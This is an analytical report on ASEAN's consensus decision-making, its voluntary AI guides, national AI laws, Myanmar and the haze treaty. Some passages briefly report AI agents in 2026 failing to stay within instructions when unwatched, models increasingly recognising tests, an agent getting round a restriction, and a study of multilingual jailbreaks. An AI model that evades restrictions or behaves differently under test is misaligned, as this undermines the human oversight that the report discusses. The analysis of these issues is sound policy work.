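Underdal recognised that reluctant governments sometimes change their position. Side payments of money, training or equipment can make a stricter rule acceptable to them, but this becomes harder as more governments need persuading. In the example, paying the member with a limit of 1 raises the common standard only to 2, because two other members have a limit of 2. To reach 4, the keener governments have to raise the limits of four members by a total of eight steps. Side payments are therefore more useful for bringing up one poor country that stands well below the rest than for winning over several governments that dislike the rule. They also give every government a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

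Governments can win concessions from a holdout by isolating it, without compensating it. In the 1980s, Britain was the most reluctant party in European negotiations about pollution from large power plants. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments compensated Britain's allies, and Britain eventually made concessions rather than hold out alone. This works only if the holdout minds being isolated, and ASEAN's principle of non-interference makes such pressure harder to apply.

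Governments can also link issues. Underdal's law covers measures that governments judge on their own merits, so one government could still accept a stricter AI rule in return for easier digital trade. Leaders can strike such bargains more easily than digital ministers because they can offer concessions in almost any policy area. However, a dispute over one item could then hold up the whole package.

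The order of proposals can also matter. If every member prefers either a strict draft or a mild one to having no rule, those who prefer the mild draft can safely reject the strict one when it comes first, because the mild one will follow. A chair who wants a stronger rule could in theory propose the mild draft first. Members who prefer the strict draft could then reject the mild one, leaving the others to accept the strict draft or have no rule. This works only if everyone believes that the second draft is the last chance, which is rarely the case in ASEAN because an unfinished text can pass to the next chair.

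Persuasion changes the limits themselves. The international relations scholar Amitav Acharya has argued that the "ASEAN Way" of informal consultation and avoiding public confrontation gradually gave governments shared habits and a sense of common identity. If he is right, a member that accepts only 1 today might willingly accept 3 after several years of meetings. This seems most likely where officials are unsure about a subject, as many still are about frontier AI, and much less likely where a rule would cost the country a large investment. Such change is also slow and cannot be scheduled.

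Supporters of consensus also reply that a weak rule that everyone accepts may achieve more than a strong rule that few follow. In *Modesty May Pay*, Finus and Maus find some support for this in a model of environmental treaties. Modest targets can attract more countries and produce a more successful treaty, though still not the best possible one.

The example with eleven members supports this up to a point. A coalition of seven at 4 achieves a total of 28, compared with 25 for a coalition of five at 5. But eight members at 3 achieve only 24, ten at 2 achieve 20, and all eleven at 1 achieve 11. Weakening the rule slightly increases the total, but weakening it as much as consensus requires in this example loses most of the benefit. Consensus does better if the members' limits are close together, or if one missing country would ruin everyone's efforts.

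### Are voluntary rules quick to make?

ASEAN's recent record only partly supports the claim that voluntary rules are faster. Supporters often argue that governments should be able to agree on a guide sooner and update it more often because it needs no ratification or new national laws.

| Text | Legal force | Main dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Guide | Voluntary | Issued in February 2024 | 14 months after the release of ChatGPT |
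| 2025 Expanded Guide | Voluntary | Issued in January 2025 | Less than a year after the 2024 Guide |
| ASEAN AI SAFE | Voluntary | Project endorsed in January 2025; declared in October 2025; not yet formally established in July 2026 | 9 months to the declaration, more than 18 to formal establishment |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Binding | Signed on 14 November 2026; due to enter into force 180 days later | Several years of negotiation |
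| South China Sea code of conduct | Undecided | Builds on a declaration from 2002; unfinished in November 2026 | More than two decades so far |

The two guides are the best evidence of how quickly ASEAN acts. It supplemented the first guide at the next annual meeting of its digital ministers, which is about as fast as its calendar allows. Even so, the supplement, which covers generative AI, appeared more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

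ASEAN AI SAFE has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that its first rollout was expected by early 2026. The ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that the network's office would be in Kuala Lumpur. But on 18 July, Kao still expected its formal establishment "within this year". The network is voluntary, so ratification cannot explain the delay, but somebody still has to pay the staff and decide what they will do.

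The digital economy agreement took longer. A Singaporean minister said that it had taken several years to negotiate and reflected the members' different levels of readiness (CNA, *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*, 2026). On the schedule given in Ranosa-Joshi's *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (2026), it would enter into force in mid-May 2027. But the agreement also requires far more of governments than a guide does, so its legal form may explain only part of the difference in speed.

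The South China Sea code shows how long talks can last when governments care deeply about the content. China and several ASEAN members have competing claims in the sea. ASEAN and China adopted a declaration on conduct there in 2002, and The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct* (2026) reports that negotiations over a fuller code have lasted more than two decades. The Philippines had promised to finish the code in 2026 and held nine rounds of talks and two meetings of senior officials. *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 80% of the paragraphs by the November summit.

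The remaining 20% includes the most important questions, such as whether the code will be legally binding and what area it will cover. The Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, estimated that the parties needed another five to six months, and ASEAN now expects to finish in 2027, according to CNA's *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude* (2026).

The code is an imperfect comparison for AI rules because China also has a veto over it and territorial disputes are unusually bitter. Delay is also not always a failure. Aries Arugay, a researcher at an institute in Singapore, told Cepeda that a weak code could restrict the Philippines and other claimants while doing little to restrain China. A weak AI rule could do similar harm if governments or the public wrongly believed it protected them.

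AI developers do not wait for these timetables. In the eighteen months between the ministers' endorsement of ASEAN AI SAFE and Kao's speech in July 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete grew about fourteenfold, at the UK AI Security Institute's estimated rate. Kao warned that AI was "outpacing most institutions' ability to keep up".

Making a rule voluntary saves time after governments have agreed, because they can skip ratification, but it does much less to help them agree. ASEAN can probably publish uncontroversial advice on AI within a year, but a voluntary limit on something that members want, such as data centre investment, could take as long as a treaty.

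### Myanmar

Consensus can also produce an agreement quickly in an emergency. Myanmar's military overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021. On 24 April, less than twelve weeks later, ASEAN's leaders met in Jakarta with the coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, and agreed on a plan known as the five-point consensus. It called for an immediate end to the violence and for dialogue among all parties, and offered mediation and humanitarian aid.

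The violence continued. The UN estimates that the civil war has killed 100,000 people and displaced more than 3.5 million, according to CP24's *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return* (2026). Myanmar, the member whose conduct was the problem, had taken part in the agreement but failed to carry it out, and ASEAN had no agreed penalty for that.

The other governments did apply some pressure. In October 2021, almost nine months after the coup, they began to keep Myanmar's military leaders out of summits, and the restriction also covers foreign ministers' meetings. They later passed over Myanmar for the 2026 chairmanship, which went to the Philippines. So even though the other members cannot expel a country, they can withhold invitations and honours it values, despite its veto.

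These penalties have lasted, but they have not stopped the war, and much of ASEAN's ordinary business with Myanmar has continued. In May 2026, for example, ASEAN welcomed the country as the seventh participant in a regional customs system. More than five years after the coup, senior officials were still discussing parts of the terms of reference for ASEAN's special envoy to Myanmar, according to another statement from that summit by ASEAN (2026).

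At the Manila summit in November 2026, the leaders kept the restrictions but offered to lift them gradually if Myanmar made "sustained and concrete progress" on the plan. Lazaro said this had to begin with an end to all violence, and that ASEAN would monitor progress (Millenas, *ASEAN sets conditions for Myanmar’s return to summit*, 2026). Thailand had wanted closer contact, and its phrase "calibrated engagement" appears in the joint text (The New Indian Express, *ASEAN seeks 'calibrated engagement' with Myanmar*, 2026). The leaders also encouraged members to pursue their own contacts with Myanmar, in consultation with the chair.

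Veto power explains the compromise fairly well. Once the restrictions were in place, governments that wanted to end them needed the agreement of those that did not, so the policy survived. But each government still controlled its own diplomacy, so some could reduce Myanmar's isolation without changing the common policy.

Myanmar is an extreme case, because a military government fighting a civil war will not give up much for a seat at a summit. A government that merely dislikes the cost of inspecting data centres might care more about being embarrassed in front of its neighbours. But embarrassment works slowly, because if a member refused to shut down a dangerous AI system, the others could exclude its leader from the next regular summit, which might be six months away.

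## What ASEAN's AI guides ask and what has followed from them

Myanmar's military broke a plan that made definite demands, beginning with an end to the violence. ASEAN's guides on AI make so few such demands that it would be hard to show that anyone had broken them. They contain sound advice, mostly for companies that build or buy ordinary AI software. Enough time has passed to look for signs that governments have used it.

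### The 2024 Guide

ASEAN's 2024 Guide is a handbook of more than 80 pages for organisations that design, develop or use "traditional AI", meaning systems that recommend, filter or predict, such as software that scores loan applicants. It leaves generative AI to a later text. Its scope is limited to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", which could mean that it either covers or excludes dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The difference matters for frontier models, because a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison.

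Two short chapters are for governments, one covering national policy and the other regional. The five national recommendations are to train workers, support AI start-ups, invest in research, promote governance tools among businesses and educate the public. None involves a regulator, a licence or a new law. The regional recommendations are to set up a working group, adapt the guide for generative AI and collect practical examples. ASEAN has since set up the working group and issued the adaptation.

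The rest of the guide rests on seven principles, which mainly concern "deployers", the organisations that put an AI system to use:

- Transparency and explainability: deployers tell people when they use AI and can explain how it reaches its decisions.
- Fairness and equity: they test for bias and correct it.
- Security and safety: they assess risks, protect the system from attack and make sure that people can step in.
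- Human-centricity: the system benefits people and does not trick them into bad choices.
- Privacy and data governance: deployers protect personal data for as long as they use the system.
- Accountability and integrity: they answer for the system's decisions and correct its errors.
- Robustness and reliability: the system copes with mistakes and unexpected inputs.

To apply the principles, an organisation places its AI system on a grid according to whether the probability and severity of harm are low or high. A system that scores low on both may run with minimal human intervention. A medium-risk system needs some human control, and people should tightly control a high-risk one.

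The guide distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system only makes recommendations, as when software suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene, like the driver of a partly self-driving car. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone, as when an online shop's software recommends products.

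The grid works least well for catastrophic risks, which are mostly improbable and very severe. One passage of the 2024 Guide calls a system high-risk if either the severity or the probability of harm is high. A later passage recommends a human in the loop "in general" when both are high. A company whose model has a small chance of causing mass death could therefore conclude that it needs tight controls but not a person approving each decision. The grid also puts an accident that kills ten people in the same box as one that kills ten million.

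Deployers may also consider whether human involvement is practical. The guide gives high-speed financial trading as a case where it would not be. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, present a similar problem. If an agent takes 300 actions an hour, a person who approves every action has 12 seconds for each. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the person catches 90% of those, a harmful action still gets through about every four eight-hour working days. The guide warns that reviewers can start approving everything out of habit, but it doesn't explain how to prevent this at such speeds.

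### A frontier model on the template

Annex A turns this advice into a questionnaire adapted from one Singapore published in 2020. Sixteen of its 39 questions concern data and its biases. ASEAN wrote it for traditional AI, but the 2025 Expanded Guide keeps the earlier practices unless it specifies otherwise, so a company can reasonably use the questionnaire for a frontier model too.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur wants to sell access to a frontier model that works as an agent, writing code and running commands on customers' computers. Six of the questions show how much the template would help the company.

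| Question, in short | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system have a clear purpose? | A product that nobody needs | The many uses of a general-purpose model that nobody planned |
| How likely and how severe is harm to users, developers and deployers? | The agent deletes a customer's files | The agent damages a hospital that never bought the product |
| In safety-critical systems, can staff take control, or can the system disengage safely? | A power plant without a manual override | An ordinary coding agent that gets round a restriction |
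| Does the data represent the conditions in which the system will work? | A hiring tool trained on too few women | Almost everything, because the company can't see the model's training data |
| Is the system robust? | Failures on strange inputs, or a lack of backups | A dangerous ability that works reliably |
| Could an independent team reproduce the results? | Careless development | Almost everything, because few organisations could afford to train the model again |

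The question about harm has the most serious gap. The guide defines a user as someone who interacts with an AI system or service, so the victims of an engineered virus would probably not count as users, and they would not be developers or deployers either. A hint beside the question suggests listing "external stakeholders", which might lead a careful company to include the general public, but it doesn't have to.

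The template also has no question about whether a model can help make weapons or break into networks, whether thieves could copy its weights, or whether releasing those weights would be irreversible. The guide's main text does list the reversibility of harm as a factor to consider. No answer in the template has a consequence. The company fills it in for itself, decides which questions are relevant, and does not send the result to anyone.

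The 2024 Guide is more useful to organisations that use AI in vital systems than its narrow scope suggests. A grid operator that answered all its questions honestly would have a way to shut the AI system down safely, a backup, and a plan for when its other precautions fail. Deployment is also the stage at which Southeast Asian governments have the most influence.

### The 2025 Expanded Guide

The policy chapters of ASEAN's 2025 Expanded Guide have a different audience, ASEAN policymakers, and the drafters expressly left out recommendations for national policymakers. This is an odd choice, because in the region only national governments can inspect a data centre or order a company to switch off a system.

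The guide mainly addresses six risks: mistakes that people take for human judgement, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright breaches, loss of privacy, and bias. The gravest dangers appear on a separate page, "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", which mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people. The page also mentions deepfake pornography, job losses and electricity use, and ends with a call for more study.

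The executive summary describes frontier and systemic risks as "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". While this would be a sensible reason to postpone work on minor harms, it is a poor one for catastrophic risks, because a catastrophe is not widespread before it happens.

The guide makes no recommendation aimed at the frontier risks as a group. The closest it comes is in the security chapter, which suggests that future guidelines should consider "frontier risks related to security" and gives phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords) and AI-written computer code as examples.

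Each of the nine policy chapters has a list headed "Areas for ASEAN to explore". The first eight chapters list twelve areas. Typically, ASEAN "can" encourage something, "could" align with an international standard or "may also wish to" consider an opportunity. None of the twelve comes with a deadline, threshold or duty. Four of the chapters are directly relevant to frontier AI.

The Expanded Guide's chapter on incident reporting suggests that organisations agree on what an incident is and how to track, document and report it. They could borrow terms from cybersecurity and the OECD, and set stricter reporting requirements for serious incidents than for minor ones. This is a reasonable place to start, because governments can't compare reports that use different definitions. But the chapter doesn't specify who should receive a report or how quickly. Singapore has since proposed a pilot reporting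 scheme.

On outside testing, the drafters recommend common benchmarks and a list of preferred tools. They admit that testing methods are unfinished and that the region needs more independent testers. They also want benchmarks to reflect Southeast Asian languages and cultures, which could improve safety. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, found that the chatbots of the time gave harmful answers about three times as often in languages with little training data, such as Javanese, as in widely used ones. A testing team in Jakarta is well placed to find such weaknesses. However, the drafters do not ask developers to give testers access to models before release, and they do not propose tests for dangerous abilities.

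The security chapter is the fullest. It covers rewards for people who report flaws, exchanges between national cybersecurity authorities, and guidelines for building secure systems, including a regularly updated library of known threats. These measures would help hospitals and banks that use AI. The chapter does not mention the theft of model weights, one of the few frontier risks that the region's data centres directly affect.

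ASEAN's guidance on safety research acknowledges that experts still disagree about how to guarantee what an AI system will do. It recommends that ASEAN bring researchers together and use national AI safety institutes as its link to the international discussion. It proposes no fund, so most of the work would fall to countries that already have an institute.

### The sentence about human control

The Expanded Guide notes that experts disagree about whether AI could become fully independent of human constraint, but it reports a broad consensus that "current technology does not have the capability to pose such risks". This statement can be checked directly.

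The statement was fair when it was written, before January 2025, and it may still be literally true. People could stop the agents in the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, and no publicly known AI system has put itself permanently beyond human reach.

The statement is now much less reassuring, though, because control requires both an off switch and a system that stays within its instructions when nobody is watching. Agents repeatedly failed to do the latter in 2026. An off switch is also useful only to someone who knows there is a problem, and the Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal about three months late. Bengio and colleagues found that models now recognise tests more often, which makes test results less reassuring too.

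The drafters also placed agents too far in the future. They defined generative AI as technology that produces content, and discussed self-improving agents working without human oversight as a concern for "the longer term". Such agents are still in the future, but other agents already act on live websites, and the guide has little advice for organisations that use them.

The lack of a review date is a more serious fault than the text's age, since any text on AI from early 2025 would be partly outdated by now. The 2024 Guide is, in its own words, a "living document" that ASEAN bodies should review periodically, but it doesn't specify how often. If the consensus on human control changes, no procedure obliges anyone in ASEAN to correct the sentence about it.

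### The roadmap, the safety network and Japan

ASEAN's digital ministers approved a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030 together with the Expanded Guide. In his opening remarks at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit, Kao (2025) said the Roadmap gives member states "practical tools to implement responsible AI practices" and called the 2024 Guide a "baseline standard". That term overstates the Guide's force, since it permits any government or company to fall below the standard.

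ASEAN AI SAFE is the first ASEAN body devoted to AI safety. In the declaration, members aim to unlock AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists the network's intended work as promoting best practices, collaboration across disciplines, training, research, and partnerships with industry and foreign governments. According to CADE, the network will support the digital senior officials and the Working Group on AI Governance, voluntarily and with respect for national sovereignty.

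Such a network could help with two of the four tasks. It could pass on warnings if members or developers gave it any, and its experts could help the working group notice when a rule had gone out of date. It could not prevent a dangerous release, and it has no authority to give companies the orders that an emergency would require.

The choice of Kuala Lumpur for the secretariat does not settle who pays for the staff. If member states contributed equally, as they do to the ASEAN Secretariat, the budget would probably be small. The network needs specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, so a small budget could leave it able to do little more than organise workshops. It is also unclear whether the network, which did not yet formally exist in July, had begun work by early December 2026.

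Money and expertise could come from outside the region. Japan has offered ASEAN three rounds of cooperation on AI in little more than a year. It proposed a "co-creation" initiative on the day the leaders issued their declaration on ASEAN AI SAFE. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the initiative's three pillars as joint projects on social problems, help with AI strategies and legislation, and training, which includes AI security.

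Digital ministers from Japan and ASEAN adopted a joint statement in Hanoi in January 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development* reports that they agreed to work together on new AI models and related laws. The statement, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) published, cites both ASEAN guides and calls for effective human oversight throughout an AI system's life.

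The most recent step concerns safety more directly. At the ASEAN–Japan summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a new partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026). EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) reports it alongside plans for energy and critical minerals. The partnership is too new to judge by results. The ASEAN AI SAFE network will need experienced testers more than another declaration, and Japan could offer them because it has had an AI safety institute since 2024.

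However, Japan cannot make commitments for the companies that build the leading models. The day before, Malaysia had called for closer ASEAN–China cooperation on AI governance and safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so an understanding with China about releasing them could in principle do more for the region's safety than an agreement with Japan, though it would be much harder to reach.

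### What national governments have done

Southeast Asian governments have written a good deal about AI, though not much of it is binding.

| Country | Main measures | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law, passed in December 2025 and in force since 1 March 2026 | Binding |
| Singapore | Model frameworks for AI (2019), generative AI (2024) and AI agents (2026); the AI Verify testing toolkit (2022) | Voluntary |
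| Malaysia | National guidelines on AI governance and ethics (September 2024); work on an AI governance bill | Guidelines voluntary |
| Indonesia | Ministerial circular on AI ethics (December 2023); draft presidential regulations on AI ethics and a national roadmap | Circular voluntary |
| Thailand | Draft decree on businesses that use AI (2022); revised draft principles for a law (2025) | Drafts have no force |
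| Philippines | National AI roadmap (2021, updated in 2024); bills in Congress, including one for a national AI commission | Roadmap voluntary |

Vietnam was the first ASEAN member to pass a comprehensive AI law, which sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers must have high-risk systems assessed before anyone uses them, and developers, providers and users all have duties when a serious incident occurs, including reporting it. Systems already in use must comply by March 2027, or by September 2027 in health care, education and finance, so it is too early to know how strictly Vietnam will enforce the law. It is likely to be more effective for a hospital that buys diagnostic software than for a foreign developer that posts a model online.

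Singapore has gone furthest without a general AI law. Its January 2026 framework for AI agents advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. This advice fits the year's incidents far better than anything in ASEAN's guides, but the framework is Singapore's own, and companies in other ASEAN countries may never read it.

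### Whether the guides caused any of it

A guide has influenced a country if the country would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but the dates and wording of the texts are useful evidence.

Singapore influenced ASEAN's guides more than the guides influenced Singapore. Its model framework, first published in 2019, has the same four parts as the 2024 Guide: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management and communication with stakeholders. The Guide's three levels of human involvement and its risk grid also come from that framework, and ASEAN acknowledges that it adapted the questionnaire from Singapore's. The nine policy chapters of the Expanded Guide match the nine dimensions of Singapore's generative AI framework, published eight months earlier, in May 2024.

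In other countries, too, much of the work began before ASEAN's. Indonesia issued its ethics circular two months before the 2024 Guide. Thailand's 2022 draft followed the European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act in listing banned uses and setting extra duties for high-risk ones. Malaysia's guidelines came out seven months after the ASEAN text and also have seven principles, but the same seven were already in Malaysia's own AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025.

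The influence of ASEAN's guides is hardest to judge in the case of Vietnam's law. Both the law and the 2024 Guide have three levels of risk, so the law's drafters may have borrowed from the Guide. But the law also makes assessment and incident reporting compulsory, as the EU's law does and ASEAN's guides do not. It also suits domestic politics, since in December 2024 the Communist Party's Politburo made science, technology and digital transformation a national priority and called for laws to support it. Vietnam would probably have passed an AI law without any guide from ASEAN.

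The clearest sign of influence is in Brunei, which had published little on AI before July 2024, when its technology regulator asked for comments on a draft guide with similar principles to ASEAN's and nearly the same title. A ready-made text saves a lot of work for a government with few AI specialists.

In January 2024, Martin Romualdez, the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said that the Philippines would propose a regional legal framework for AI, based on its own draft legislation, when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. But in 2026 the country concentrated on helping small businesses use AI.

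In October 2023, Reuters reported that ASEAN had also sent the draft of its first guide to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment, while EU officials were trying to persuade Asian governments to adopt stricter rules. No one knows how many companies now follow the guide, because none has to report whether it does. ASEAN published examples from six organisations, including the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek and Singapore's education ministry, but all six volunteered and two were part of Singapore's government.

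ASEAN's AI guides mostly collected ideas already circulating in the region, especially in Singapore, and gave them legitimacy across the region. They probably had the most effect in countries without their own AI policy. There is little sign that they led any government to regulate more strictly than it had planned.

### The case for voluntary guidance

Voluntary guidance can be worth having even if it changes few policies at first. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the best-known case for it in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They argue that binding agreements take time to negotiate and limit governments' freedom. These drawbacks are greatest when governments don't know how an issue will develop, because they fear committing to a rule that turns out badly. Softer agreements let them cooperate sooner, compromise despite their differences,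 and learn enough to decide later whether they want a firmer agreement.

AI in Southeast Asia seems to fit this description well. The technology is uncertain, governments want to keep their freedom to act, and countries such as Singapore and Laos differ greatly in their capacity to regulate it. Supporters of ASEAN's approach can therefore claim that the guides create a shared vocabulary, cost little, allow for unequal capacities and prepare the way for law. The record supports some of these claims better than others.

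The guides have given officials from all the members some shared vocabulary, such as "developer", "deployer" and "human-in-the-loop", and foreign partners such as Japan cite the texts. But this vocabulary does not extend to catastrophic risk. ASEAN has no agreed definition of an AI incident and no threshold for calling a model "frontier", and it measures severity with a two-by-two grid. If a developer in California warned all eleven governments about a dangerous flaw, their officials might have no common scale for judging how urgent it was.

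The guides were cheap to produce, and a small company can work through the questionnaire without hiring a lawyer. For ordinary harms, they are probably worth the effort even if only one company in ten discovers a biased dataset. For catastrophic risks, the low cost is a warning sign. The necessary measures, such as testing laboratories, secure data centres and emergency teams, are expensive, and the guides are cheap because they require none of them. The guides also do harm if ministers come to believe that they have dealt with the problem.

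The strongest of the four claims is that non-binding guidance leaves room for unequal capacities. A compulsory testing regime would be meaningless in a country without testers, and a government that signed up to one would either break the rule or pretend to follow it. Brunei could adopt what it needed from the 2024 Guide and leave the rest. But flexibility does not raise any country's capacity. For a weakest-link task such as guarding model weights, letting every country proceed at its own pace leaves the weakness in place. Training and equipment would help, so the budget of ASEAN AI SAFE and the details of the Japanese partnership matter more than another guide.

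Personal data protection offers a precedent for the claim that guidance prepares the way for law. ASEAN adopted a voluntary data protection framework in 2016. Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore already had data protection laws, and Thailand (2019), Indonesia (2022) and Vietnam (2023) followed with binding rules. However, the EU's strict data protection law took effect in 2018, and companies everywhere had to adapt to it, so ASEAN's framework may have contributed only a little. Even if the framework did lead to the later rules, they took between three and seven years to follow.

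Vietnam moved faster on AI, passing its law 22 months after the 2024 Guide, but the law seems to draw mainly on other sources. ASEAN is not preparing a binding rule on frontier models.

Abbott and Snidal's argument also depends on governments learning more about what they want by trying out a soft rule and seeing what happens. That requires information, and ASEAN's guides produce hardly any. Companies don't report whether they use the questionnaire, governments don't report incidents to ASEAN, and no one has to review the texts by a given date. After nearly three years, the members know little more about how the 2024 Guide works in practice than they did when they adopted it.

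ASEAN could fix much of this without making anything binding. The digital ministers could agree to review both guides at each annual meeting. Before the meeting, every government could submit a few pages on the incidents it had learned of and the parts of the guides it had used. Reporting would not be legally required, but the other ten members would notice if a government sent nothing.

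## Haze pollution: a binding treaty without enforcement

A government that ignored such a reporting scheme would risk little more than embarrassment. ASEAN's response to smoke from forest and land fires offers some evidence on whether a legal duty would work better. Its members adopted a voluntary plan in 1997 and a binding treaty in 2002, but in 2026 they had one of their worst fire seasons on record.

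### The fires and their cost

Most of the smoke comes from the Indonesian island of Sumatra and from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Farmers and companies there burn vegetation to clear land, often for oil palm or for pulpwood for paper mills. Such burning is illegal in Indonesia but cheaper than removing trees with excavators, according to *NEA issues legal notices under haze law to 10 Singapore-based companies* (Hamzah and Begum, 2026).

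Peat, a naturally waterlogged soil of partly decayed plants, makes the smoke much worse. Companies drain it to plant on it, and once dry it can burn underground for weeks. A large peat fire often goes out only when the rains come, and they come late in El Niño years, when unusually warm water in the Pacific brings drought to Indonesia.

The fires of 1997–98 first made haze a regional emergency. *Indonesia's Fires and Haze* (Glover and Jessup, 1999) put the damage in 1997 alone at about US$4.5 billion, of which it attributed about $1.4 billion to the smoke. The total included lost timber and crops, medical treatment, missed working days and cancelled holidays. Luca Tacconi's 2003 review of the evidence put the cost of the smoke lower, at $674 million to $799 million. An Asian Development Bank study estimated losses of about $9 billion for 1997–98, including damage from the drought.

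Doctors rarely record smoke as a cause of death, so researchers have to estimate deaths indirectly. In *Air Quality and Early-Life Mortality* (2009), the economist Seema Jayachandran used Indonesia's 2000 census to compare the number of surviving children from each birth month in smokier and less smoky places. Smokier places had fewer surviving children than expected among those due to be born, or still very young, during the 1997 fires. She estimated the loss at about 15,600 fetal, infant and child deaths. Marlier and colleagues (2013) used satellite data and atmospheric models to estimate how much smoke people breathed that year, then applied known links between pollution and disease. They estimated about 10,800 extra adult deaths from heart and circulatory disease across the region.

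For 2015, Koplitz and colleagues (2016) used a similar method and estimated 100,300 deaths: 91,600 in Indonesia, 6,500 in Malaysia and 2,200 in Singapore. Crippa and colleagues (2016) estimated only about 11,900. Much of the gap arises because Crippa's team counted deaths from short-term exposure during the worst weeks, while Koplitz's team relied on research into long-term exposure, which captures later deaths but may not suit a few months of very heavy smoke. Indonesian officials had directly attributed only about twenty deaths to the haze, which is certainly too low.

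The World Bank put Indonesia's economic losses in 2015 at $16.1 billion, or 1.9% of the country's output. Its estimate covered farming, forestry, transport, tourism, school closures and environmental damage, but only the short-term costs to health.

The 2026 season may be more expensive. The Jakarta research institute CELIOS estimates that damaged assets and disrupted business alone will cost $18.6 billion, and Deccan Chronicle's *Indonesia Fire Losses Could Hit $30 Billion, Research Warns* (2026) gives a possible total of $30 billion. Experts put Singapore's loss at S$2.32 billion, 4% more than in 2015. The air quality index in the Sumatran city of Palembang reached a record 1,477 on 16 October, according to Tehusijarana (2026) in *‘We’re breathing in the smoke even as we sleep’*. That corresponds to about 800 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, more than fifty times the World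 Health Organization's recommended daily limit.

About nine-tenths of the damage in Glover and Jessup's estimate, and of the deaths in Koplitz's, fell on Indonesia itself, so haze is only partly a case of one country harming its neighbours. Indonesia as a whole would gain a great deal from stopping the fires, but the companies and farmers who start them save money by burning, while most of the harm falls on other people. A treaty between governments therefore has to change the behaviour of companies and farmers who are not parties to it.

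### From a plan to a treaty

ASEAN's environment ministers adopted the Regional Haze Action Plan in December 1997, within months of the worst smoke. They asked each country to draw up a national plan against fires and divided the regional work among three members. Malaysia led on prevention, Indonesia led on firefighting, and Singapore, which already hosted a regional weather centre, led on monitoring. The regional plan was voluntary, and large fires broke out again in East Kalimantan early in 1998.

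In June 2002, ASEAN adopted the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution in Kuala Lumpur, and all ten members at the time signed it the same day (ASEAN, 2002). It creates legal duties, but most of them let each government judge its own performance.

| Subject | What a member must do | What it can still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch fire-prone areas, fires and smoke, and send data to a regional centre at regular intervals | How complete the data are |
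| Prevention | Take measures to prevent and control fires | Which measures are enough |
| Response | Mobilise people, equipment and money | How many, and how soon |
| Information | Answer requests from affected neighbours if the smoke comes from its territory | How much to reveal |
| Assistance | Nothing, until it asks for help or accepts an offer | Whether to let foreign firefighters in |

On 16 October 2026, Singapore's environment minister, Grace Fu, offered Indonesia civilian help with firefighting and cloud seeding, a way of encouraging rain. Indonesia declined the firefighting help, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026). Indonesia was entitled to refuse because the treaty allows foreign assistance only with the consent of the receiving country (last row of the table).

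Article 27, a single sentence, requires members to settle disputes "amicably by consultation or negotiation". The treaty sets no deadline for these talks and provides no court or arbitrator if they fail, so a neighbour that accuses Indonesia of breaking its duty can resolve the dispute only with Indonesia's agreement. The treaty also does not provide for fines, compensation or suspension.

The haze treaty is high on obligation, low on precision and close to zero on delegation, the three dimensions that Abbott and colleagues use to describe international law. Its text was probably about as strict as the most reluctant important member would accept, and that member still took more than twelve years to ratify it.

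The treaty took effect on 25 November 2003, after Singapore, Brunei, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam and Thailand supplied the six ratifications it needed. Laos followed in 2005, Cambodia in 2006 and the Philippines in 2010. Indonesia, which produced most of the smoke, deposited its ratification only on 20 January 2015, after its parliament gave approval in September 2014. By then the treaty had bound most of the countries that suffered from the smoke for over a decade.

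That was predictable, because the rule counts ratifications regardless of which countries ratify. An ASEAN agreement on data centre security could have the same flaw if six members without large data centres could bring it into force without Malaysia. The drafters could instead require ratification by the main host countries, though that would give each of them a second veto.

### The missing centre and the missed targets

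An annex to the 2002 treaty describes a regional coordinating centre, which was to collect data, assess the danger and help members arrange assistance. By December 2026 the centre was still not fully operational. The ASEAN Secretariat and the weather centre in Singapore performed some of its functions in the meantime.

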